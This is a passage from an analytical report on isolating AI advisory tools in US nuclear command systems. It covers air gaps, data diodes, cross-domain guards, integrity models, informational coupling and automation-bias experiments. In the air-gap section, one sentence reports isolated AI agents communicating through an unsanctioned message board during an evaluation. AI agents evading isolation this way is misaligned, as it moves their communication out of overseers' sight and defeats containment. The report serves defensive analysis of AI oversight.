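The command posts of 1980 could partly check NORAD's analysis because they also received data directly from the satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars. Data from the older radars that watched for intercontinental missiles reached them only through NORAD. A modern warning centre could likewise keep at least one channel that does not pass through the shared model and show that channel's readings separately.

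Opponents of counting early warning and decision support as critical are right that a second sensor makes an error in the first less dangerous. A component that handles data from both sensors should therefore get the strictest treatment, because an error there could affect both.

### Whether AI would reduce false alarms

Advocates of AI in early warning can reply that strict rules would keep out a technology that prevents false alarms. Saltini and colleagues expect AI that combines data from several sensors to reduce false positives and confirm real threats faster. Agahi adds that analysts may struggle to get through the growing volume of sensor data in a crisis.

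Developers have no real attacks to train a model on, but the 3,703 routine conferences suggest that they have plenty of examples of events that are not attacks. A warning satellite has to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so it also reacts to many natural events, and each one that officers identify becomes a labelled example. Forden and colleagues report that, after 1983, engineers changed the hardware and software of Russia's warning system to filter out rare reflections, and that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena for designing later systems. This supports collecting such data, but it does not show that a neural network would use them better than conventional software.

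The likely effect of AI differs across the three false alarms. In 1983, a model trained on several years of sunlight and cloud data might have recognised the reflection, but the satellites had only just entered service, so those data did not exist yet. In June 1980, an anomaly-detection program could have detected that the command posts were receiving contradictory numbers, but officers saw this within minutes. The repairs that followed were a new message format, a few checks and an extra display, none of which needs machine learning. In 1979, a classifier would probably have made matters worse, because the test data were designed to look like a Soviet attack and it could have labelled them as one with high confidence.

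Public evidence for the benefit consists mostly of development projects, such as Northrop Grumman's program for reducing false tracks, and experts' expectations. To establish the benefit, developers would have to report how many false tracks their system removes, how often it misses a launch, and how often it causes errors in two channels at once. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends checking whether a simpler upgrade or a change in doctrine could achieve the same result at lower risk.

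### Grading by use

A middle position is to grade warning and decision support by risk instead of treating them as wholly critical or wholly exempt. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop informally put maintenance and early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, and planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk ones.

Their low rating for early warning applied to "classic AI", meaning rule-based programs that merge streams of data, so it may not conflict with the case for inclusion. They became more worried when the discussion turned to generative AI. A single grade for early warning is therefore too coarse. The software control categories of MIL-STD-882E are more useful because they depend on how people use an output.

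Before June 1980, for example, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. A false number on his display could send crews to their aircraft within two minutes, so the display needed a high grade, at least for that action. Afterwards, he had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data under most conditions before raising the alert, which would justify a lower grade even with the same chip in place.

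Most learned components could probably be graded by how soon someone must act on the output, whether that person has evidence that does not depend on the same model, and what happens automatically in the meantime. A program that sorts old satellite records for analysts would rank low. A model that merges infrared and radar data into a single attack assessment would rank at or near the top, and there would be a strong case for keeping it out of the warning system until its developers could show how often it misinterprets the data from both sensors.

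Grading also partly addresses the worry about frozen software. NORAD's separate test centre let engineers test changes without touching the live system, and officials approved its purchase in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. A warning programme could update low-graded tools often and test changes to high-graded ones at such a centre first. Someone would still have to assign the grades, and the workshop's participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3.

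## Network barriers: air gaps, data diodes and cross-domain guards

Partitioning separates programs that share a computer. Many machine-learning tools for warning and decision support would run on other computers, often on a different network from the one that carries launch orders. Their isolation then depends on what lies between the networks. Engineers can leave the networks unconnected (an air gap), join them with hardware that passes data in only one direction (a data diode), or put a device between them that inspects each message (a cross-domain guard).

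The US government calls the area on each side of such a barrier a security domain, meaning a system that runs at one security level under one authority. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing, counts even the data wiring inside a vehicle as a domain.

### Air gaps

The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the US government's most sensitive computers, defines an air gap as an interface where two systems have no physical connection and data crosses only by hand, under human control.

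Data can cross an air gap because an isolated network still needs software updates, new cryptographic keys and replacement parts from outside. In a presentation for Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers parts of US nuclear weapons, Bachicha lists "sneakernet" (people carrying storage media between machines) alongside data diodes as a way to move data between domains.

An air gap stops a program on the outside network from sending a command across automatically, and an intruder who has taken over that network from sending one remotely. But anything people carry across still gets through, including any errors they have made.

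Air gaps have failed through maintenance work and through removable media that brought malicious software inside. Adam gives this kind of infection as a reason to install a permanent, filtered connection instead. An air gap that staff cross every day with memory sticks may expose a network more than a good guard would. It is a stronger barrier for a network that rarely needs new data, because staff can inspect each transfer carefully. Officials also need to check that the isolation is real: in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR reported that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

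### Data diodes

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, according to *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no software error or stolen password can reverse the flow.

A computer that sends a file over an ordinary network usually waits for the receiving computer to acknowledge it, then resends any part that was lost. Acknowledgements cannot return across a diode, so manufacturers add software at both ends. NIST's definition of a *unidirectional gateway* includes software that copies databases and imitates the servers that computers on each side would normally communicate with.

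The sender still gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it can send several copies. If it sends three copies of each block, and each copy has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost, all three will be lost for about one block in a trillion. But a broken fibre would stop all three.

This is a problem for missile warning, because a silent line could mean that nothing is happening or that the link has failed. The sender can transmit filler messages at regular intervals so that the receiver notices if they stop. NORAD was using such messages in 1980 when a faulty chip turned them into attack warnings. A diode would still have delivered those false warnings.

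GCSB's *Diodes*, part of the New Zealand government's security rules, notes that one-way flow requires separate paths for incoming and outgoing data. A site with one diode in each direction therefore has a two-way connection, although an attacker would find it harder to use than an ordinary one. Describing a network as "behind a diode" means little without stating which way the diode points and whether another path leads back.

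### Cross-domain guards

The Committee on National Security Systems defines a guard as a computer system that acts as a gateway between two systems with different security policies and is trusted to control transfers between them. Guards are a type of cross-domain solution, which the National Security Agency's (NSA's) *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes as a controlled interface for accessing or transferring information between domains. The NSA oversees cross-domain solutions for the whole US government.

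According to Adam, a guard connects networks at different security levels, allows only a few services, such as e-mail or file transfer, and filters their content instead of forwarding network packets. A firewall, by contrast, normally joins networks at the same security level.

Suppose an advisory model sends reports on suspected missiles. Each report contains a time, a position, one of three labels ("missile", "not missile" or "uncertain") and a confidence score from 0 to 100. An engineer could build a guard for these reports from the measures in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US government systems:

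1. The guard splits the report into its fields and confirms from the content, not just the file name, that it is a missile report.
2. It compares the fields with a complete list of permitted formats, lengths and characters. Anything that is not on the list fails.
3. It checks the values. A confidence score of 140 fails, and so does a fourth label.
4. It writes a new report from the values it has accepted and discards the original, along with anything hidden in the original's layout. NIST considers this one of the most effective ways to stop malicious attacks.
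5. A second filter, built from different code, repeats the checks, so that a single programming error cannot defeat both. The filters run one after the other, which prevents a report from bypassing either of them.
6. The guard blocks any report that fails and records the result.

This works well because the report is limited. Three labels and 101 possible scores give 303 combinations, so testers could check how the display shows each one. A language model's written summary is much harder to filter. If the guard allowed 300 characters from a set of 40, there would be about 10^480 possible texts.

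NIST suggests human review where a guard cannot decide automatically. The reviewer would normally check whether the text is safe and permitted to cross, not whether a missile has been launched. A reviewer who also had to judge the assessment would need the sensor data and would be doing the warning officer's job.

Guards don't fit well on the path of a launch order. NIST calls for controls that keep encrypted data from bypassing the filters, for example by decrypting or blocking it. A guard could inspect an encrypted critical signal only if it had the key, but it could then interpret the signal, which would make it nuclear critical software under the Air Force's impact test. Guards make more sense at the edge of a command system, where advice and sensor data come in.

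Cross-domain solutions also include an "access" type that transfers no user data. An operator on a high-security network opens a window onto a lower-security one, sending it keystrokes and mouse movements and receiving only a picture of the screen. Adam reports that this type has the most units in use. An officer in a command centre could use it to read an advisory model's conclusions, even though no file or message from the model would enter the command network.

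### Raise the Bar

Raise the Bar is the NSA's programme for making cross-domain solutions more secure. The NSA intends it to apply to every such product that protects classified US government information or is sold for export. The agency updates the requirements each year to address new threats and weaknesses.

The Pentagon can use a cross-domain product only if it is on an approved list maintained by the NSA's cross-domain office. A new product goes through a laboratory assessment, then further tests at the site where it will operate or where staff configure it. The Air Force Research Laboratory guard described in *X-ARBITOR* joined the list after months of laboratory assessment. Adam warns that a programme should expect building a guard from scratch to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars, so most programmes buy or modify an existing one.

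After approval, a guard inside a weapon system needs regular patches for as long as the system is in service, and the vendor supplies all of them. Patching is awkward for nuclear systems because the Air Force may field only the configuration it has certified. Adam suggests implementing guards in hardware, such as programmable chips, which can reduce the long-term cost for many weapon systems. The Air Force's software rules also cover programmable chips, so a guard built on one would still need nuclear certification if it handled critical signals.

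The NSA distributes the detailed requirements through Intelink, a government network, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the laboratories test. The public descriptions concentrate on leaks, malicious content and attacks on the guard. A mistaken missile label is none of these, so a guard could deliver one and still meet every public aim of Raise the Bar.

### Why direction matters

Secrecy and integrity place opposite demands on the direction of data flow. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains the difference using a missile's target coordinates. Secrecy prevents the enemy from learning the coordinates, and integrity prevents the enemy from changing them.

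The best-known model of secrecy grew out of work by Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. It gives every program and file a security level and applies two rules:

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is the same as its own or lower.
- A program may write to a file only if the file's level is the same as its own or higher.

The second rule stops a top-secret program from copying a war plan into an unclassified file. With both rules in force, information can move only upwards, even if some programs are malicious.

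MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) introduced the Biba model, which protects integrity instead. Its levels represent trustworthiness, and the strict version reverses both rules. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to files no more trustworthy than itself. Information can then move only downwards, so untrusted data cannot reach a trusted system.

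A diode that carries data from an analysis network into a more secret command network follows the Bell-LaPadula rules, because data can enter the command network but secrets cannot leave it. But if the analysis network is less trustworthy, the same diode breaks the Biba rules by letting untrusted data into a trusted system. Advice from a machine-learning model has to travel in this direction. Reversing the diode would satisfy Biba, but the officers would receive no advice and the command network's secrets could leak out.

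Designers need to give each system separate levels for secrecy and trust. Ray (2018), in *CS 556*, shows that if a single set of levels serves both purposes, the two models conflict and no information can pass between levels.

Engineers could put a model that predicts equipment faults on a network with the same classification as the weapon system but a lower level of trust. A diode could carry status data from the weapon system to the model without breaking the rules for secrecy or trust. The Air Force already allows a similar one-way arrangement for frequently updated software. A problem arises only when the model's output has to go back to someone who makes decisions about the weapon.

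*Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, describes another difference between secrecy and integrity: a program cannot leak a secret without reading it, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. An engineer can therefore stop an advisory model from leaking war plans by never giving it any, but has no comparable way to stop it from producing a false assessment.

### What happens when untrusted advice arrives

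MITRE also described a more flexible integrity policy, called the low-water mark. It allows a trusted program to read untrusted data but lowers the program's trust level to match:

new level = the lower of the program's level and the data's level.

Suppose launch orders have level 3, a warning display has level 2 and an advisory model's output has level 1. When the display program reads the model's output, its own level drops to 1. It can no longer write to anything at level 2 or 3, so the untrusted data cannot spread upwards through it. The program can recover only by restarting. MITRE found this "rather disagreeable" because a program could lock itself out of files it needed.

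The policy would be unworkable if applied to people, because a warning officer who read the model's assessment would immediately lose the authority to report an attack. Command systems have to let officers read doubtful information and then issue statements that others trust.

Secrecy rules need similar exceptions. Sandhu describes a case where secret information may move to a lower level only after a sanitising process removes whatever must stay secret. A guard can do this by deleting a field. The equivalent process for integrity would take in an untrusted assessment and release only a true one, so it would need evidence about the missile itself.

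In practice, the officer has to make this check using separate sensor data. An officer who only forwards the label gives it the authority of an official assessment without adding any evidence.

Even perfect protection against tampering would not solve this problem. MITRE defines integrity as keeping to a set standard of behaviour, and adds that the definition does not cover how good the standard is. A classifier has integrity in this sense when it runs exactly as its developers certified it, even if it mistakes sunlight on clouds for a rocket.

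### A worked layout

Suppose an advisory model runs on a secret analysis network. A guard passes its reports to a display in a top-secret command centre and sends nothing back. The launch network has no connection to either, and staff there accept only orders with valid authentication codes.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Guard before the display | Malformed reports, unlisted labels, program code, secrets going back to the analysis network | Any correctly formed report, whether true or false |
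| Gap before the launch network | Every automatic message or command from the other two networks | Anything a person carries across or enters |
| Authentication of launch orders | Orders without valid codes | Any order with valid codes, whatever the reason for it |

Suppose the model misreads a reflection and reports a missile with a confidence of 94. Every field has a permitted value, so the guard rebuilds the report and sends it to the display. If the officers accept it and the President orders a launch, staff will send a genuine order with valid codes. Every barrier will have worked as intended, and no data from the model will have reached the launch network.

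The barriers would still stop an intruder who took control of the model from using it to send a launch command, steal the codes or change a genuine order on its way to the crews. The intruder would have to persuade people instead, and those people might have other evidence and time to check.

Replacing the guard with a diode would protect the command centre's secrets just as well, but would let malformed reports reach the display and perhaps crash it. Engineers could use both, with the guard checking the content and the diode blocking any data from flowing back.

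An analyst could also read the model's output and report it to the command centre by telephone. The analysis network would then be fully air-gapped, but the officers would still receive the same false assessment. None of these changes would produce noninterference, a formal guarantee that one component's actions do not affect what another can observe, because the officers are supposed to receive the model's output.

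A radar channel that bypasses the model would help the officers more. It would carry data in the same direction as the advice, so it would need its own guard or diode.

### Checking every bit

Under paragraph 8.13 of the Air Force's software manual, weapon-system software must validate data "down to the bit level" from equipment the Air Force has not certified. This applies even to hardware that the NSA or the Energy Department has approved, as well as to navigation units, flight controls and environmental sensors that could affect critical signals. Software must check critical signals the same way, wherever they come from.

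The software examines the bits to check that each item has a permitted value. If one part of a message determines how to interpret another, the software must validate that part first. For example, a message might begin with a code indicating that the next 25 bits contain a latitude. The software confirms that the code is valid before reading the latitude. Otherwise, a wrong code could make it treat a latitude as something else.

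Suppose that a message stores latitude in 25 bits, as a whole number of hundred-thousandths of a degree from −9,000,000 at the South Pole to 9,000,000 at the North Pole. Of the 33,554,432 possible bit patterns, 18,000,001, or about 54 per cent, are valid latitudes. If a fault replaced the latitude with random bits, a range check alone would miss the error more than half the time.

For critical signals, the Air Force therefore also requires messages to be protected against accidental corruption, deliberate corruption and forgery. A strong authentication tag would catch nearly all the random changes that a range check misses.

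None of these checks shows that the latitude belongs to the intended target, because a genuine sender can attach a valid tag to a wrong number. Detecting that error requires an independent source for the target's position.

Paragraph 8.13 covers software in nuclear weapon systems, so it would not normally apply to a warning display in a command centre. A guard could run much the same checks there, with the same limit.

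### What is public about US nuclear networks

No public map shows US nuclear networks or the barriers between them. In its public instruction on surety, the Department of Defense assigns the NSA to provide cybersecurity products and services for systems that transmit, process, store or display information related to nuclear weapon systems. The NSA also looks for weaknesses in the software, firmware and hardware the department uses in those weapon systems. These duties suggest that officials do not rely on isolation alone.

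The Pentagon also allows some connections to isolated systems. Adam writes that cross-domain solutions can carry commands and status messages between the components of a weapon system, and that they are typically installed on satellites, aircraft and naval vessels. He does not say which nuclear systems have them.

Some nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap that analysts call entanglement. The infrared satellites that watch for intercontinental missiles also detect shorter-range missiles in conventional wars. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, built to work through jamming and nuclear war, carry messages for both nuclear commanders and conventional units. An enemy who attacked these satellites to weaken conventional forces would also damage nuclear command, and US leaders might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike.

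Entanglement also makes it harder to decide where to start isolating an advisory model. Developers may build a model for conventional operations, where the rules are looser, and its output may later appear on a screen that nuclear staff use. The Defense Innovation Unit's proposed software for space and missile threats, for example, is not described as an NC3 system. If officials put barriers only around systems labelled "nuclear", they could miss the point where such a tool's output enters a nuclear decision.

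Until 2019, the Air Force's Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to nuclear forces, used eight-inch floppy disks. Equipment that old is hard to maintain, but it offers an intruder few modern network connections. This isolation is partly a result of its age rather than of design. Newer equipment is easier to update but also easier to connect, so engineers have to design the isolation deliberately. Adam notes that the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and forces across the services adds complexity as more systems connect.

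Replacing old systems can also reduce the entanglement of nuclear and conventional communications. The Space Force's Evolved Strategic Satcom programme aims to provide new satellites for nuclear command, while other programmes serve conventional units. Separate satellites would make it easier to control which data reach nuclear commanders, but they would not help if both networks carried the same AI-generated assessment.

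Choosing the direction of a link during design is easier than adding a barrier later. Adam advises programme offices to consider whether changing a system would remove the need for a cross-domain connection. Offices replacing NC3 equipment could ask this about every proposed link to an advisory tool, starting with links to networks that carry launch orders.

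## How advice steers a decision it cannot technically reach

Even behind network barriers, an advisory model can influence a launch decision through the people who read its output. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams et al., 2025), a report for the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a concern among the organisation's advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other new technologies can undermine the information humans use to decide.

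### What informational coupling is

Informational coupling occurs when a decision depends on a component's output but the component has no technical access to the system that carries out the decision. The decision depends on the output if changing only the output, with the same sensor data, people and available time, would change the probability of at least one possible decision. The component has technical access if it can send a signal to the system or alter its state.

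A telephone call can create coupling without a network connection, and a data link creates none if it leads to a screen that nobody consults.

Coupling also differs from a software fault because it exists even when the program works perfectly. It is usually the reason for buying the program, since advice that never changed a decision would be worthless. Unlike a cyberattack, coupling doesn't require an adversary.

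Cutting a cable, fixing a bug or expelling an intruder may therefore leave the coupling in place. Li, Mao and Zdancewic make the related point in *Information Integrity Policies* that access control stops unauthorised users from modifying data but does not assure integrity end to end.

### Noninterference

Computer scientists can state formally that one party has no influence on another. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) called this noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They describe a system as a machine with a state. Users issue commands that can change the state, and what each user sees depends on the state.

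To find out whether a group of users interferes with another user, take a sequence of commands and delete every command that the group issued. The group is noninterfering if, for every possible sequence,

what the other user sees after the full sequence = what that user sees after the shortened one.

Suppose an advisory model posts the word "missile", a technician resets a clock, and a launch crew then opens its message queue. If deleting the model's step never changes the queue, in this or any other sequence of events, the model does not interfere with the crew.

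Whether an air-gapped model is noninterfering depends on where an analyst draws the boundary of the system. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that their approach also applies to manual systems and to mixtures of people and computers. If the boundary contains only computers, the air-gapped model is noninterfering. If it also contains the warning officers and the President, deleting the word "missile" may change whether a launch order ever reaches the queue, so noninterference fails. Goguen and Meseguer's formal model leaves out anything users learn outside the system. An analyst who excludes the staff could therefore produce a correct proof that ignores information passed by telephone.

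*Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) still gives noninterference as the baseline policy for integrity, and *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity* (Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld) likewise describes trusted output that is independent of untrusted input. Like the strict Biba rules, noninterference would forbid any useful advice from an untrusted model.

### A person as the permitted channel

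*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) deals with systems where one part should influence another, but only through a named intermediary. Its main example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. Readable messages arrive on one side, their contents pass through an encryption unit and their address headers through a bypass, and both leave on the other side. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this design because it can only forbid any influence between the two sides, which would stop all traffic, or permit it, which would let unencrypted text through.

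Rushby adopted Haigh and Young's earlier idea of deleting fewer commands before making the comparison. A command stays in the sequence if a permitted chain of later commands could have passed on its effects. The policy is called intransitive because A may influence B, and B may influence C, without A being allowed to influence C directly.

An advisory-only design has the same structure. The model may influence an officer and the officer may influence the launch system, but the model may not influence the launch system directly. (The "officer" here stands for everyone between the warning display and the launch crew, including the President.) The order of events then matters:

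- The model posts "missile", the officer sends a message, and the crew opens its queue. The officer acted after the model, so the policy permits the model's output to affect the queue.
- The officer sends a message, the model posts "missile", and the crew opens its queue. Nobody could have passed the label on, so deleting it must leave the queue unchanged. If the queue changes, there is a hidden path and the design has failed.

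This guarantee is valuable, and engineers can establish it for the computers. Rushby proved that it holds if the machine properly enforces its access rules and the launch system cannot read any storage location that the model can change.

However, the policy does not limit how much passes through the intermediary. Rushby calls specifying what the intermediaries must do "a separate problem". In one of his examples, an intermediary adds two numbers and writes the total where another part of the system can read it. The policy would also allow the intermediary to copy one of the numbers unchanged, just as it would allow an officer to forward every label without looking at it.

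Stricter definitions do not solve this. In *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, van der Meyden (2007) reports his earlier criticism that the definition Rushby used permits some flows that the policy, informally understood, should forbid. Some of his alternatives let an intermediary pass on only what it has observed, but an officer who has read the word "missile" has observed the whole message and can pass on all of it.

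*Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) explains that programmers use "endorsement" to mean an explicit permission that lets untrusted input influence trusted data. An officer who reports a model's assessment as an official one is endorsing it in this sense. Each endorsement in a program can be a marked line of code that reviewers can find and question, whereas in a command post it can be any sentence the officer speaks.

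Goguen and Meseguer wanted to avoid "trusted processes", parts of a system that are allowed to break its general security policy. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to let any part act without limits and preferred precise rules for how each part interacts with the rest. An advisory-only design that merely requires a human intermediary treats that person much like a trusted process.

### Measuring the influence

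The strength of the coupling can range from zero to complete control, and a simple exercise could measure it. The exercise staff toss a coin to decide whether a warning aid displays "attack" or "no attack", so its output is independent of the simulated sensor data. Suppose that, over many trials, the operator reports an attack in 96 per cent of cases when the aid displays "attack" and in 4 per cent when it displays "no attack". The aid has then shifted the probability of an attack report by 92 percentage points. If the operator had ignored the aid, the two rates would be equal, as noninterference requires.

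Information theory gives another measure. The operator reports an attack half the time overall, so someone who knows nothing about the aid faces one bit of uncertainty about the report. For someone who knows what the aid displayed, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04 ≈ 0.24 bits.

About 0.76 of the decision's one bit therefore comes from the aid. This quantity is called mutual information, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Millen with connecting it to noninterference in 1987. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider call the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs "contamination". An advisory-only design would satisfy Rushby's policy whether that amount was 0, 0.76 or 1 bit.

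The number of bits can understate the aid's influence when alarms are rare. If the aid displayed "attack" in only 1 event in 1,000, the same two rates would give about 0.004 bits, because nearly all the events in the average would be quiet. But a false "attack" would still make the operator 24 times as likely to report an attack. For nuclear warning, the 92-point difference between the rates is the more useful figure.

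Officials could not take these rates from operational records, because the records could show the same 96 and 4 per cent even if the operator never looked at the aid. This would happen if the operator and the aid were each right 98 per cent of the time, their errors were independent, and half of the events were attacks. They would then agree in 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96 per cent, of cases. The exercise therefore needs a coin toss. Information theorists have also developed measures, such as directed information, intended to separate causal influence from correlation.

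Adding more people to the chain may weaken the aid's influence less than expected. If a commander sees only the operator's report and follows it at the same two rates, the aid still shifts the commander's conclusion by 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85 points. A third such person reduces the shift to about 78 points. If separate evidence made each of the three more sceptical, so that what they were told shifted their conclusion by only 50 points, the aid's influence would fall to 12.5 points.

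An accurate aid ought to change what people conclude, so a large influence is not a fault in itself. The size of the influence indicates how much of the aid's error people will carry into their decision. Real values for this influence would have to come from experiments with people.

### Routes of influence

Agahi expects advances in AI to improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. These improvements would also change what officers see, which includes more than the displayed label.

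A model can first affect a decision by selecting what an officer sees. An officer whose screen shows 12 of 400 sensor tracks will think about those 12. The other 388 are still available, but in a crisis there may be no time to open them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information. As the amount of information grows, decisions depend more on whatever filters it.

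Ranking options can steer a decision in a similar way. A planning tool might score five options at 81, 80, 79, 40 and 35 and show them as a numbered list. The commander sees a first, second and third choice, although the top three are practically tied. The order also depends on what the score rewards. If it rewards military damage, waiting for better evidence will rank last because waiting destroys nothing.

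A stated confidence can mislead even when the number is correct. Suppose a classifier detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless events, and 1 event in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 events, it will flag 99 attacks and 999 harmless events, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. If the display shows "99% accurate", a hurried officer may take an alarm to mean a 99 per cent chance of attack.

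An omission can make a set of true statements misleading. "Infrared sensors show five launches" means something different if the next sentence is "Radar shows none." Clarkson and Schneider use a separate measure, called suppression, for information missing from a program's output. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the officer's screen indicates that anything is missing. When an aid normally flags threats, the lack of an alert can also mislead, because the officer may take it to mean that there is no threat.

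The timing of advice can matter as much as its content. If a label appears a minute before the radar data, the officer may read the data as confirming or contradicting the label instead of judging the data independently. If the same label appears two minutes before a decision is due, the officer may have no time to check it. Slovic and Lin also fear that AI could speed up escalation spirals, which would leave less time for every later check.

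Summaries can omit the source of a claim. An analyst asks a language model about a suspicious shipment and pastes the answer into a report. A second agency cites the report. Another model is then used to summarise both documents, and its summary presents the two agencies as agreeing. The reader takes this as corroboration, although both documents repeat a single claim generated by the first model.

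### Influence from outside nuclear command

Something close to the start of that sequence seems to have happened in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026), an intelligence report circulating across the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The report was wrong, and an analyst had used AI to prepare it. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

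The account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and Keating adds that it leaves unclear exactly how the analyst used the AI. Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's retelling of the CNN story, gives more detail. In its version, a chatbot had probably mixed public material with internal government information, and the analyst had made the result look like a professional report. Officials found the mistake when they reviewed the intelligence again.

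Armed troops boarding a Chinese ship could have started a crisis between two nuclear powers, even though no nuclear command system was involved. In such a crisis, warning officers in both countries would have been more inclined to believe an ambiguous alarm.

Shanahan had described this kind of indirect pathway a year earlier, in September 2025. He argues that even if officials carefully monitor AI inside nuclear command, its use in neighbouring conventional and intelligence systems will influence nuclear decisions. He adds that the people making those decisions may not know AI has shaped their understanding of events.

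For example, a navy might use a model to track submarines in a conventional conflict. The model wrongly classifies several contacts as missile submarines leaving port. An intelligence summary calls this an unusual dispersal of nuclear forces, and a briefer repeats the phrase to the President. An hour later, a satellite detects a possible launch. The President now has a reason to believe the warning, even though an audit of every nuclear command system would find no AI.

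Shanahan worries that small errors could have disproportionate effects once many models feed into one another, and that people under stress and short of time would be less likely to notice them. He thinks language models are an underestimated part of the problem, because staff may use them for ordinary work whose results later enter nuclear planning without attribution. At the time, he judged these models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. They have improved much since then, but his point about attribution does not depend on their accuracy. Better models could make the attribution problem worse, because staff would use them more often and see less reason to mention that they had.

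He wants national security leaders to require staff to disclose explicitly when they use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also calls for studies of its possible influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, before a crisis leaves no time for them. Disclosure would help with the summary that has lost its source, but less with the submarine tracker, because the briefer who repeats the phrase may not know that a model was involved.

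### Human advisers steer leaders too

Shanahan concedes that some of these effects may differ little from those before AI. Human staff also choose what a President reads, put options in order, leave out caveats and lose track of sources. A national security adviser would also fail a noninterference test, and might well shift a decision by more than 92 points. Global Times reports that many Chinese internet users blamed the ship incident on old weaknesses in American intelligence, citing the false claims about weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan.

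A good argument for keeping machine learning away from leaders therefore has to rest on differences between human and machine advisers, not on influence alone. Not all of these differences favour the human.

Human advisers and models differ mostly in accountability. An officer who hides a doubt knowingly risks a career. A model has nothing comparable at stake, and responsibility for its advice is spread over the developer, the office that bought it and the analyst who used it. But software can keep an exact record of its inputs and outputs, while people forget or tidy up what they said. If anyone survives to read it, such a record makes it easier to find out what went wrong.

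Human advisers may also make more varied mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the loss of the differences in thinking that let people recognise what a shared model cannot. If the intelligence agencies, the warning centre and the President's staff all use one model, an error may look like agreement among three institutions. Human institutions can fail in this way too, as they did with the claims about Iraq. According to Global Times, CNN's story criticised US agencies for using different models without a common standard of rigour. But using different models makes shared errors less likely if the models fail on different inputs. The agencies could adopt common tests and still use different models.

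The difference in scale is harder to dispute. An aide with a fixed idea can brief only a limited number of people in a day, while one model can write thousands of summaries for offices that have no contact with each other. A single update to the model can change all of those summaries overnight. An attacker who corrupts the model would reach far more readers than one who recruits an aide.

A language model is also harder to question effectively than a human adviser. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from or explain how uncertain it was. With AI, she said, it is much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data originated. A President can ask a human briefer, "Have you seen the radar data yourself?", and learn something from a hesitant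 answer. A language model can answer questions too, but its explanation of its own conclusion is a weak check on that conclusion.

Before a crisis, testers can give a frozen model the same case 10,000 times, changing one detail each time, and record when its advice changes. They could not do this with a national security adviser, so the model can be easier to assess in advance. The tests would show how the model behaves, but officials would still need exercises with real staff to find out how much that behaviour changes their decisions.

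## What people do with machine advice: the experimental evidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have measured the influence of machine advice by giving students, pilots, doctors, cadets and members of the public advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. They have found both automation bias and the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

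### Silent aids and false instructions

Much of the later research builds on *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). In that experiment, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

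Each student steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Some students also had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

An omission error occurs when someone misses an event because the aid gave no alert. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

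A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong instruction. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

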